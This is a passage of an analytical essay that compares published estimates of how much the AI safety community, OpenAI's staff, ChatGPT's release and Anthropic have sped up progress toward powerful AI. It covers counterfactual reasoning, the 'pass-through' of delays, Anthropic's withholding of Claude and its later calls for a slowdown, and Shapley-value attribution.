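In the alternative world, nobody pursues AGI for years, but computing keeps getting cheaper and more people can afford to try training a large model. Eventually one of them gets a promising result and persuades investors to pay for a bigger one. Progress is then startlingly fast because of the overhang, the computing power that had become available but had not yet been used for AGI. The commenter had done "somewhat fringe AI stuff" for fun before moving into safety research, and was almost certain they would have noticed the opportunity themselves.

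The commenter expected the alternative world to reach AGI less than 48 months after ours, even if ours had a ten-year head start. They thought 48 months allowed time for one or two more generations of chips and for the engineering work of building the systems, which has to be done in sequence. They also doubted that the head start was that long.

This is a pass-through of less than 0.4. The amount of catching up it requires seems quite achievable. Suppose serious work on AGI began with DeepMind in 2010 and succeeds in 2030, after 20 years. A world that started in 2020 and finished in 2034 would have to do the same work in 14 years, which is 30% less time. It would have better chips from the beginning, along with whatever the rest of computer science had learned in the meantime.

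The same reasoning makes the higher figures difficult to defend. At a pass-through of 0.4, a five-year speed-up would require a head start of twelve and a half years. That would mean that, without the community, nobody would have started on AGI in earnest until about 2023, three years after Google trained Meena. A ten-year speed-up would require a head start of 25 years, with no equivalent of DeepMind until 2035. The pass-through could be higher for such long delays, because once cheap chips are plentiful, each further year in which nobody tries sets progress back by almost a full year, but a defence of the higher figures would then have to explain why nobody would try.

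In reply to the person who had expected 10 to 40 years, someone else thought that, unless hardware progress stopped, computing would become so cheap within a decade that someone would try what the labs were doing in 2023. Falling prices also made a seven-year delay to ChatGPT hard to believe. Even if prices only halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost about $3 million a decade later, which many start-ups and universities could raise.

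Another forum commenter, arguing about whether anyone could stop AI, compared it to the telephone, saying that someone would eventually build one as long as shops sold batteries, amplifiers and wire.

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar view, that "if the compute is there, the AGI will come". He illustrated it with an impossible experiment, training a model with around 10^50 operations on all the data people have ever produced and on every game. He gave this a 50% chance of success with the algorithms of 2013 and perhaps 80% with those of 2023. If he was right, ten years of research would have mattered surprisingly little with unlimited computing power.

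But 10^50 operations is about 10^24 times as many as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The experiment supports the idea that enough computing power can replace clever methods. The head-start argument depends on how many years of ordinary hardware progress would replace the transformer, which the experiment can't show.

The commenter acknowledged this weakness, saying that the alternative world could take as long as ours only if a surprisingly large amount of progress had come from insights that had to follow one another. They thought most progress had come from trying things at random and from hardware making new designs practical, and that several designs could have performed about as well as the transformer. Later estimates attribute more than half of recent progress to better algorithms, which is more than the commenter's account suggests, but they don't show that the improvements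 had to come in order.

The head-start argument is convincing against a speed-up of ten years or more, but much less convincing against one of five years. The 48-month limit was the commenter's intuition about how long engineers need, and it could easily be wrong by a year or two.

The commenter also expected the alternative world to care even less about safety. They thought the community had gained several leading labs that at least claimed to take the problem seriously, "for the price of a few years", and they weren't very confident that this was a bad deal. The person who had helped revive LessWrong went further and would not have traded the forum's entire history for five more years. They thought that without the forum, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem.

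### People who went to work at OpenAI

The community also supplied the labs with staff. Between 500 and 600 people used the Lightcone offices. One of the post's two writers said "a huge component" of the offices' effect was causing people to work at organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the 2023 discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant, Greenblatt guessed that everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist or longtermist motives had together sped up AI by 6 months to 3 years. (Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect future generations.) He added that he tended to think this speed-up was larger than other people he talked to did.

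He didn't explain how he arrived at the range. OpenAI was about seven and a half years old at the time, so if the whole speed-up came from work done in that period, the range implies that these employees made the entire field progress 7% to 40% faster throughout. Christiano credited himself with only a few tenths of a percent.

A small group of employees could reach 7% only if some of them did something decisive, and training GPT-3 is the obvious candidate. Cottier's best guess for its effect on Google and DeepMind is six months, which matches the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The top of the range is harder to justify because it would require GPT-3 to have mattered far more than Cottier thought, or the same people to have been responsible for several other advances that rivals were slow to match.

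Someone replied that they wouldn't have expected having effective altruists at OpenAI instead of other people to make such a large difference. This is a good objection, because OpenAI would have hired other people for those jobs. If they had been equally capable and just as keen on scaling, the speed-up would be close to zero. Greenblatt's figure is right only if the replacements would have been much less able, or much less willing to bet on large models. That is plausible for replacements of the people who led the work on GPT-3, but not for replacements of most of those who joined after it succeeded.

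His figure also covers fewer people than the estimates in the Lightcone thread. It leaves out DeepMind, Anthropic, and the influence of the community's ideas on outsiders such as Altman. If Greenblatt was right about OpenAI's staff, the whole community's speed-up was probably larger, and a five-year speed-up would no longer look extreme.

He thought their work on capabilities was probably bad by itself, but that having them at OpenAI was probably good overall because of their safety research and their influence on the company.

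### Christiano on the harm from OpenAI

In a LessWrong comment written before GPT-4 came out, Christiano said he thought OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI, and that this was a significant downside the company hadn't adequately considered. Safety-minded employees had objected to several of the decisions that caused this, and he connected the dispute to many departures, though not directly to his own.

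But he also thought that LessWrong's users significantly overestimated the harm the acceleration had done so far, and he suspected that acceleration wasn't OpenAI's largest effect. He said the users' numerical estimates tended to be "at best debatable", and often wildly overconfident.

He didn't give his own estimate in months. Most of his arguments were about how bad each lost month was, so someone could accept all of those and still believe the speed-up was five years. For instance, he disagreed with the view that safety researchers had made very little progress over the previous ten years, but he thought it was reasonable. If that view were right, losing a month of their work would have done little harm.

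The argument that overhang makes delay dangerous was common at OpenAI in its early days, and he took it more seriously than many on LessWrong did. He thought avoiding some of this risk had probably been worth more than all the direct safety work researchers would have done with the extra time five years earlier.

A reader asked him how he could believe this and still think the acceleration was bad. He replied that it had other harms, and that a larger one was leaving the safety community less time to grow. He thought the arguments for acceleration had been wrong even in the early days, and that motivated reasoning had probably helped them spread inside OpenAI.

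Christiano guessed that a year's acceleration would reduce humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%, and noted that about 1% of people die each year anyway. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, the benefit of having it a year earlier might offset the added risk for someone who cared only about people alive today. Another reader objected that losing 1% of people is very different from a 1% greater chance of losing everyone, along with all future generations. Christiano would presumably have agreed, since he had limited the comparison to what he called "myopic altruism" and said that he cared more about future generations than people at OpenAI did.

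An increase in extinction risk of "less than 1%" per year of acceleration could still be large. With eight billion people alive, an increase of one percentage point means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

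## Estimates of Anthropic's effect

When Anthropic started in early 2021, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and DeepMind had been working towards AGI for more than ten years. Estimates of the first labs' effect depend on a guess about how long it would have taken anyone else to try to build AGI. Estimates of Anthropic's effect hardly need that guess, because several rivals were already trying.

Suppose Anthropic is on course to reach some capability on 1 March 2027, and its closest rival on 22 March. Without Anthropic, the world would get that capability three weeks later. An extra lab's direct contribution is limited to its lead over the next lab, and a lab that isn't in the lead contributes nothing directly. It can have a larger effect only by influencing its rivals. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view in 2023 that another competitive lab would add much less now that ChatGPT was out.

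Estimates of Anthropic's effect also have to account for what its staff would have done without it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reports that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Without Anthropic, some of them would presumably have stayed and sped up OpenAI. Their work on GPT-3 is part of OpenAI's effect, although critics often count it against Anthropic.

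### How an extra lab could speed up the field

People most often say that Anthropic may have sped up AI by putting pressure on rivals. A LessWrong writer who reviewed Anthropic's strategy point by point, some time after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, thought the company was shortening timelines "at least a little", though not by much. Companies have commercial reasons to test their products properly, since a buggy launch is embarrassing, but a serious competitor gives them a reason to test less. The writer thought Anthropic mattered to OpenAI because it was one of only two or three real competitors.

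Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his strategy of setting an example on safety works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He gives no figure. Shortening the tests on a finished model gets a product out sooner but doesn't speed up research, so powerful AI should arrive sooner by only part of the time gained this way.

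Rivals could also copy Anthropic's methods. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) said that the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The LessWrong writer knew of no important leak from Anthropic about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek had made the approach obvious. But rivals can learn a lot from a product, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. In July 2023 Anthropic's chatbot could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a web browser. Even a severe critic of the company agreed that none of this was a major advance.

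Perrigo reports that by 2024 Anthropic had grown from about 50 employees to about 500 and raised more than $7 billion. Spread over three and a half years, that is $2 billion a year, or 0.4% to 1% of the $200 billion to $500 billion that Habryka guessed the world was investing in AI in 2023. If none of this money would otherwise have been invested in AI and the increase was permanent, the formula used for ChatGPT's investment gives a speed-up of 4 to 9 days when total investment grows by 50% a year. Counting each dollar three to five times, as Habryka did for money aimed at AGI, and assuming fourfold annual growth gives 3 to 13 days.

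These figures are probably too high for that period, because much of the money would have gone to other AI companies. They leave out everything Anthropic raised later, including another $4 billion from Amazon in November 2024.

The newest route is using AI to do AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was "speeding up our work". As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations cites another figure from the company, that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

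Writing eight times as much code doesn't make a lab progress eight times as fast. Christiano estimated that putting 10% more people onto capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%. If that ratio held for an eightfold increase, a lab would move a little less than twice as fast. He can't have had so large an increase in mind, but the speedup would still be smaller than the increase, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

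One LessWrong commenter looked for signs that Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful system, had sped up the company's research. Anthropic already had Mythos when it released Claude Opus 4.7, yet Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the earlier trend on a capability index. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so one point is about four weeks of progress, which was within the margin of error. The commenter concluded that Mythos hadn't sped up research enough to show, but allowed that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's outputs, in which case Opus 4.7 could have fallen below the trend without Mythos.

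A few months later, Amodei thought the speed-up had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He thought this was starting to happen across the industry. If so, most of the acceleration would have come without Anthropic. But small estimates of Anthropic's effect could prove too low if automation makes leads grow. A lab that is three weeks ahead of its rivals and researching twice as fast would soon be further ahead.

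### How it could slow the field down

Anthropic may have slowed OpenAI by taking the people who had led its work on GPT-3. The loss wasn't crippling, since OpenAI released GPT-4 a little over two years after they left. The split also wasted some effort because the two labs had to solve the same problems separately. But it gave investors a second lab to fund and gave each lab a competitor, which may have sped up AI. Nobody has published an estimate of whether the slowdown or the speedup was larger.

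Anthropic also campaigns for AI regulation, though its record is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies. But it objected to parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill, including the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred, and gave qualified support only after amendments. The governor vetoed the bill.

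In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies, which could have slowed all three labs if any had reached the point of stopping. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

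If the promise had held, it would have slowed the field mainly by persuading others. In the two-lab example, the world would still get the new capability on 22 March even if Anthropic stopped altogether.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic has one well-documented delay, the release of its chatbot Claude. It finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it and had his staff continue safety tests. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

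*Core Views*, the company's account from that month, dates the first version of Claude to spring 2022. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it, and had begun offering it to the public once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. Amodei has since put more weight on competition. In a February 2026 podcast he said he had worried about starting an arms race, NDTV reports, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Both reasons make the company look good, but the 2023 statement shows that Anthropic didn't invent the story years later, and Perrigo thinks the chance it gave up was probably worth billions of dollars.

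If Anthropic had launched Claude in late August 2022, and Claude had caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the rush into AI would have started about three months earlier. In that case, holding Claude back would have delayed powerful AI by four to seven weeks, based on Christiano's guess that a third to a half of a delay lasts. Both figures would roughly double if the spring version had been good enough to release.

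The true figure is probably lower. Anthropic had about 50 employees and might not have been able to serve 100 million users. It might also have sold Claude only to developers, and OpenAI had offered developers ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months without attracting much attention.

More importantly, these weeks are the difference between withholding Claude and releasing it. Withholding Claude gained no time compared with a world without Anthropic, because that world would have had no Claude to release. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic avoided harm it could have done, but it can't make the company's overall effect a delay.

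Anthropic may have sped up AI without releasing anything. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a rumour about an Anthropic product. In a LessWrong discussion of *Core Views*, one participant gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that would have brought ChatGPT forward by three months, a 30% chance gives an expected speed-up of about four weeks, before allowing for pass-through.

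Someone defending Anthropic replied that OpenAI, not Anthropic, had chosen to release ChatGPT. They ranked a lab's options by how much each speeds up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and selling it. That ranking seems right, and it puts Anthropic's conduct in 2022 somewhere in the middle. Another participant answered that an action can be very bad even if worse ones were available.

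Amodei told TIME that he suspected withholding Claude was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Withholding a model can postpone a race only until another lab releases one. In this case, that happened about three months later, and a race began.

### What critics and supporters concluded

Few people have put a number on Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI. In 2023, Karnofsky's critic suggested three to five months, which is the only figure for the whole company. A guess of about three months by simeon_c covers only how much Claude 3 sped up OpenAI's next models. Later writers have said whether Anthropic sped AI up or slowed it down, but not by how much.

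The LessWrong writer who found a small present effect also thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had together "probably" shortened timelines significantly. These views are consistent, because Anthropic gave OpenAI a competitor for its lead in 2021, whereas by 2025 several companies were racing and would have continued without Anthropic. But the writer combined the founding with Amodei's work at OpenAI, so we can't tell how much of the earlier effect was Anthropic's.

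The same writer worried more about Anthropic making the race worse than about it making the race shorter. The company had talked publicly about gaining a lasting advantage, which could encourage other companies and countries to race for AGI in a more hostile way. The writer thought a credible change of course by Anthropic would help, depending on how the company went about it.

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 made a much harsher case, which the critic acknowledged was one-sided. The critic called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists" and drew heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In Hao's account, Amodei wanted OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a model that used a few dozen was considered large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should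 build the model as fast as possible, then hold it back and use the lead to make it safe. Instead, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product within months.

The critic also argued that the scaling-laws paper of January 2020, co-written by four of Anthropic's future founders, had led competitors to scale faster. Amodei's circle had justified all this partly by saying that someone else would soon have done the same. The critic disagreed, because Google's leaders had rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out.

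The only estimate in the post is a guess that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by "at least a few years", and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The evidence on GPT-3's rivals supports a slightly lower figure of one to three years. The guess also covers only OpenAI's effect on a single milestone. The critic argued only that Anthropic's actions after 2021 were "less bad" but still added to the damage.

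Hao's account strengthens the case that Amodei personally made a difference to GPT-3, but others wanted to build it too. Sutskever was keen to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Without Amodei, they might have built a smaller model first and reached GPT-3's size about a year later.

In the replies, one reader agreed that Anthropic's leaders had advanced timelines "by some significant amount" and that releasing GPT-3 had brought no direct safety benefit. The reader still thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come early, because otherwise companies that cared less about safety would have scaled up language models later, with a larger overhang. The critic objected that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia to develop and make more chips. The reader accepted this but didn't think it changed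 the trade-off. The reader also thought that an ordinary employee joining one of the labs today would have very little effect on timelines.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that the company shortens AI timelines and intensifies the race to some degree, but judges that its opportunities to do good, such as sharing alignment research and evidence of danger, outweigh this. When he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about the version without it.

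Carlsmith warned in a footnote that a comparison of the world with and without Anthropic has to include what all of its staff would be doing instead. The world without Anthropic looks better if they would have been doing safety research at universities or working for governments than if they would have been building models at OpenAI. Carlsmith was less sure than he would have liked that Anthropic was good for the world, and he put a double-digit probability on the technology it builds destroying humanity's future. He was about to become an employee and acknowledged that this could distort his views.

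| Whose view | Date | Effect of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's critic | 2023 | Anthropic's existence | Powerful AI three to five months sooner |
| simeon_c | 2024 | Claude 3 | OpenAI's next models about three months sooner |
| LessWrong writer | 2025 or later | Anthropic's current work | Sooner, "at least a little" |
| LessWrong writer | 2025 or later | Anthropic's founding and Amodei's work at OpenAI | Significantly sooner, no figure |
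| Effective Altruism Forum critic | 2025 | Anthropic's work since 2021 | Sooner, no figure |
| Carlsmith | November 2025 | Anthropic's existence | Sooner, no figure |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Being the leading lab | Sooner, no figure |

### From follower to leader

Some of Anthropic's early investors had the impression that it would not push the frontier. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic was genuinely reluctant to do so, because it took costly steps to hold back, but that this reluctance eventually faded. A company that stays slightly behind can speed up AI only by prompting its rivals to move faster. By March 2024, Claude 3 was on some measures the most capable publicly available system, and from then on Anthropic could also speed up AI directly by introducing new capabilities sooner.

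In 2026 Anthropic began asking for a slowdown. In June it supported a pause, provided that several leading labs in several countries also stopped (Fortune, 2026). Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. In July Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

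Some people doubted Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The Next Web pointed out that within six months Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model, called for a slowdown, and then released the model anyway.

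Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone was that this would mostly hand the lead to someone else. That is close to an estimate of its own effect, because if the field would hardly slow down without Anthropic, then Anthropic is hardly speeding it up. The claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that being ahead accelerates the field, unless most of the acceleration is already irreversible. It may be, since rivals that hired more people and bought more chips to compete with Claude wouldn't give them up just because Anthropic stopped.

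In his September essay, Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the risks from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Christiano similarly thinks speeding up AI by a week matters less early on than later. This view makes the founders' work on GPT-3 easier to excuse, which favors Amodei, but it also implies that each week by which Anthropic speeds up AI today does more harm than a week did then.

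In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on security first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) covered the delay. This delay had a stated length, unlike the 2022 decision about Claude.

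Anthropic waited six weeks, but the field could lose much less time. If Anthropic was three weeks ahead of its closest rival, the wait would delay the frontier by three weeks, and if it was behind, not at all. Its researchers can also keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model may be better when it arrives. The frontier would be delayed by the full six weeks only if the other labs waited too. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) in September had asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading labs instead of one-off decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also wants to pace development.

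## Why the estimates differ so widely

The table lists the published estimates that include a figure, roughly from the shortest speed-up to the longest. It leaves out figures that people only attributed to others, such as the 10 to 40 years that one LessWrong member expected to hear.

| Who and when | Whose effect | Event | Method | Figure | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 or later | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | Share of the field's progress | A few days | A wild guess |
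| Christiano, 2023 or later | The same | The world noticing AI | None shown | A week | None |
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | Extra investment, plus judgement | 1–4 weeks | Hadn't thought about it much |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | Extra investment, weighted towards AGI | 8–16 weeks | "Huge uncertainty" about the weight |
| Pichai, 2025 | ChatGPT's release | Google's own chatbot | Knowledge of Google's plans | A few months | "Maybe" |
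| simeon_c, 2024 | Claude 3 | OpenAI's next models | Judgement | About 3 months | None |
| Karnofsky's critic, 2023 | Anthropic's existence | Powerful AI | Earlier product releases | 3–5 months | Only vaguely quantitative |
| Commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI's releases | Chatbots from Google and others | Judgement | About 6 months | "Probably" |
| Cottier, 2022 | Knowledge of GPT-3 | Larger models at Google and DeepMind | Study of how rivals built theirs | 6 months | 90% interval of 1–18 months |
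| Cottier, 2022 | OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws | Someone else's discovery of them | The same study | 6 months | 90% interval of 1–18 months |
| Cottier, 2022 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | When the field expected such a model | Weighted average of three methods | 11 months | 90% interval of 5–17 months, probably too narrow |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Effective altruists and longtermists at OpenAI | Powerful AI | None shown | 6 months to 3 years | Tended to think it was higher than others did |
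| Lightcone commenter, 2023 | The whole community | Powerful AI | Head start, less catching up | Under 4 years | None |
| Effective Altruism Forum critic, 2025 | OpenAI's existence | A ChatGPT-like product | Historical argument | At least a few years | A guess |
| Another commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI's bets on scale and RLHF | ChatGPT-like capabilities | Judging by eye | 3–7 years | "Not a very confident number" |
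| Another Lightcone commenter, 2023 | The whole community | Powerful AI | None shown | About 5 years in expectation | None |
| Habryka (evidently), 2023 | The whole community | Powerful AI | Judgement | 3% chance of more than 10 years | "Maybe" |

Five years is about 600 times as long as three days, but most of that gap comes from people answering different questions.

### Different questions

Only eight of the 17 estimates are about the arrival of powerful AI. The others are about a chatbot, a language model or the moment the world noticed AI. Among the eight, the estimated speedup grows with the size of the actor: days for one researcher, weeks for one product, months for one company, and up to several years for a large group of employees or a whole community.

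People who answered roughly the same question gave much closer answers:

- On how much ChatGPT's release sped up powerful AI, the midpoints of Christiano's and Habryka's ranges are 2.5 and 12 weeks, which differ by a factor of about five.
- On how long Google would have taken to release a chatbot without pressure from OpenAI, Pichai said a few months and a forum commenter said about six.
- On how much later a ChatGPT-like system would have come without OpenAI, one critic said at least a few years and another said three to seven.
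- On the whole community, one commenter said under four years and another said about five. Habryka's 3% chance of more than a decade works out at an average of 2.9 years if the speed-up follows an exponential distribution.

Some figures that seem to conflict also fit together once they refer to the same event. The commenter who gave 3 to 7 years was dating a ChatGPT-like system, while Greenblatt's 6 months to 3 years was for powerful AI. Suppose the pass-through is 0.4, so that 40% of the chatbot's speed-up carries over to powerful AI. Then:

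0.4 × 3 years = 1.2 years

0.4 × 7 years = 2.8 years

Both results are within Greenblatt's range, but the commenter was judging OpenAI as a company, while Greenblatt was judging only its employees with effective altruist or longtermist motives. If those employees accounted for half of OpenAI's effect, their speed-up would be 0.6 to 1.4 years, still within the range. If they accounted for a tenth, it would be about six to fifteen weeks, which is outside the range.

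This test is easy to pass because Greenblatt's range is so wide. Any pass-through between 0.17 and 0.43 would bring the whole 3-to-7-year estimate inside it. Passing the test also doesn't show that the two agreed. The commenter thought progress depended mainly on insights, which implies a pass-through close to 1, so they would probably have said that OpenAI brought powerful AI itself forward by roughly 3 to 7 years.

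Christiano's two figures for his own work may be related in the same way. If his work made the world wake up to AI a week sooner and brought powerful AI forward by three or four days, the pass-through was 0.43 to 0.57. That is close to the range of a third to a half that he suggested to Patel, though he may have mentioned the week only as an example.

### Underlying trends or single decisions

Christiano and Habryka really do disagree about ChatGPT, by a factor of five. Some of the gap comes from growth rates that neither man stated, and some from Habryka's guess that the extra money went more directly towards AGI. But in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano described a more general difference between them. He tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka thinks events are "more contingent and random". Christiano said he tended to find Habryka's explanations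 implausible for other technologies too.

Fundamentals are conditions that are the same for everyone, such as the price of chips, the amount of text available for training and what customers will pay for. If they set the pace of AI progress, removing one company changes little, because the same conditions lead someone else to do similar work. If single decisions set the pace instead, the arrival of powerful AI could depend on whether a few people at OpenAI chose to train GPT-3.

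The two men had apparently disagreed about this before ChatGPT came out. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had doubted that a lack of RLHF was holding back commercial products, because if it had been, more people interested in capabilities would have been working on it.

The argument that someone else would soon have made the same advance is much stronger in a crowded field than in a small one. When hundreds of well-funded teams want to sell chatbots, one of them will soon use any cheap way to make chatbots better. In 2017, very few people were trying to make language models useful, so an opportunity could easily have gone unnoticed for years.

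Karnofsky and his critic had a similar disagreement about Anthropic. Karnofsky expected the leading labs to face plenty of competition whatever any one company did. The critic found that in 2023 almost no other company had deployed products at the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The critic thought Google hadn't been a serious rival for months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer after ChatGPT, and again after GPT-4. The critic was also generally wary of the argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it assumes we know a lot about the alternative world and leaves out indirect effects, such as a new competitor convincing investors that competition is possible.

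Even with more rivals, an extra lab could change what others attempt. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that after DeepSeek released R1, there were still few enough labs aiming at AGI that one more made the goal seem real and made other companies and countries afraid of missing out.

Recent progress gives some support to explanations based on fundamentals. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued at the faster rate, and extending that trend would have produced better forecasts than his. Such a steady trend would be hard to explain if everything depended on a few people's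 choices.

Steady progress doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. Progress also sped up in 2024, and a few decisions at the leading labs could have caused that.

Christiano seems closer to the truth about 2022, when several companies had most of what they needed for a good chatbot. Habryka's view better fits the years before GPT-3, when few people would pay for a very large model and many dismissed the results. This is one reason estimates that reach back to the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI are so much larger than those for one product.

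### Effects that add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected that Habryka's $10 billion gave ChatGPT too much credit. He listed nine other influences on AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI and how surprisingly well transformers worked. If Habryka credited each of them as generously as ChatGPT, Christiano argued, their effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

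A commenter replied to this objection with the example of the two co-founders who each needed the other. If their company brings powerful AI forward by 12 months, each founder's effect is 12 months, and the two effects add up to 24, although together the founders brought it forward by only 12.

The sum of individual effects can also be too small. Suppose two labs are about to make the same breakthrough, and either one's success would bring powerful AI forward by 12 months. If one lab disappeared, the other would still make the breakthrough, so each lab's individual effect is zero. But if both disappeared, powerful AI would come 12 months later. Every lab in a race can therefore truthfully say that it made no difference, even if the labs together sped up AI a lot.

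The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. Each contributor's share, called the Shapley value, is the amount they would add by joining, averaged over every possible order of joining. With the two founders, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12 months, so each gets six. The two labs also get six months each, because the first to join adds all 12 and the second adds nothing.

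The shares become unequal when the contributors have different roles. Suppose the two founders would have sped up AI by 10 months on their own, and a funder's money raises this to 12 months. The money has no effect unless both founders are there to use it.

| Order of joining | Founder A adds | Founder B adds | Funder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, funder | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B, A, funder | 10 | 0 | 2 |
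| A, funder, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B, funder, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Funder, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.7 |

The averages add up to 12 months, apart from rounding. The ordinary counterfactual effects are 12, 12 and 2 months, which add up to 26.

Each measure suits a different purpose. A founder deciding whether to start the company should consider the full 12 months, because that is how much difference the decision makes. Someone dividing the blame afterwards may prefer Shapley values, because they count each month only once.

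None of the estimates in the table uses Shapley values, which would be hard to calculate because they require a date for powerful AI under every combination of contributors. That means 8 dates for three contributors and 1,024 for ten. Each contributor's share also depends on which others are counted. If a third founder had been equally indispensable, each founder's share would fall from six months to four, even though nobody had behaved differently.

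The founders example answers only part of Christiano's objection. If all nine influences on his list had been indispensable, their effects could correctly have added up to 900%. A total of 100,000% would require a thousand indispensable influences. Some of the nine clearly weren't indispensable, since investment in AI would hardly have collapsed if Google had never trained PaLM.

Effects can also seem to add up to more than 100% when one cause works through another. Habryka attributed half of the variation to products, and 25% of that half to better chips. (He gave this as 17.5% of all variation, but it is 12.5%.) He said this share and ChatGPT's weren't meant to add up to 100%. Chips had some of their effect by making products like ChatGPT possible, so adding the two shares would count that part twice.

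Christiano then noticed a problem with his own objection, writing that variances should add up to 100% but effect sizes needn't. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical swing away from the average. If AI investment typically swings by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion contributes only 10², or 100. So 100 independent causes of that size would account for all the variance, although their effects would add up to $1,000 billion.

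This makes Habryka's claim easier to defend. His guesses about total investment imply a typical swing of $100 billion to $250 billion. If products account for half of the variance, a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT would explain this much of the product-related part:

10² / (0.5 × 100²) = 2%

10² / (0.5 × 250²) = 0.3%

He had thought he needed to defend 8% to 20%.

But variances simply add up only when the causes are independent, and the ones on Christiano's list aren't. Microsoft, for example, couldn't have invested in OpenAI if OpenAI hadn't existed. Even weak correlations matter a great deal when there are many causes. With 100 causes of $10 billion each and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the typical swing would be $330 billion instead of $100 billion. So there is less room for large effects than Christiano's correction suggests.

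An effect can be larger than the variation from year to year. Google exists every year, so its existence explains none of that variation, but the world would surely have invested much less in AI in 2023 without Google.

### Who made the estimates

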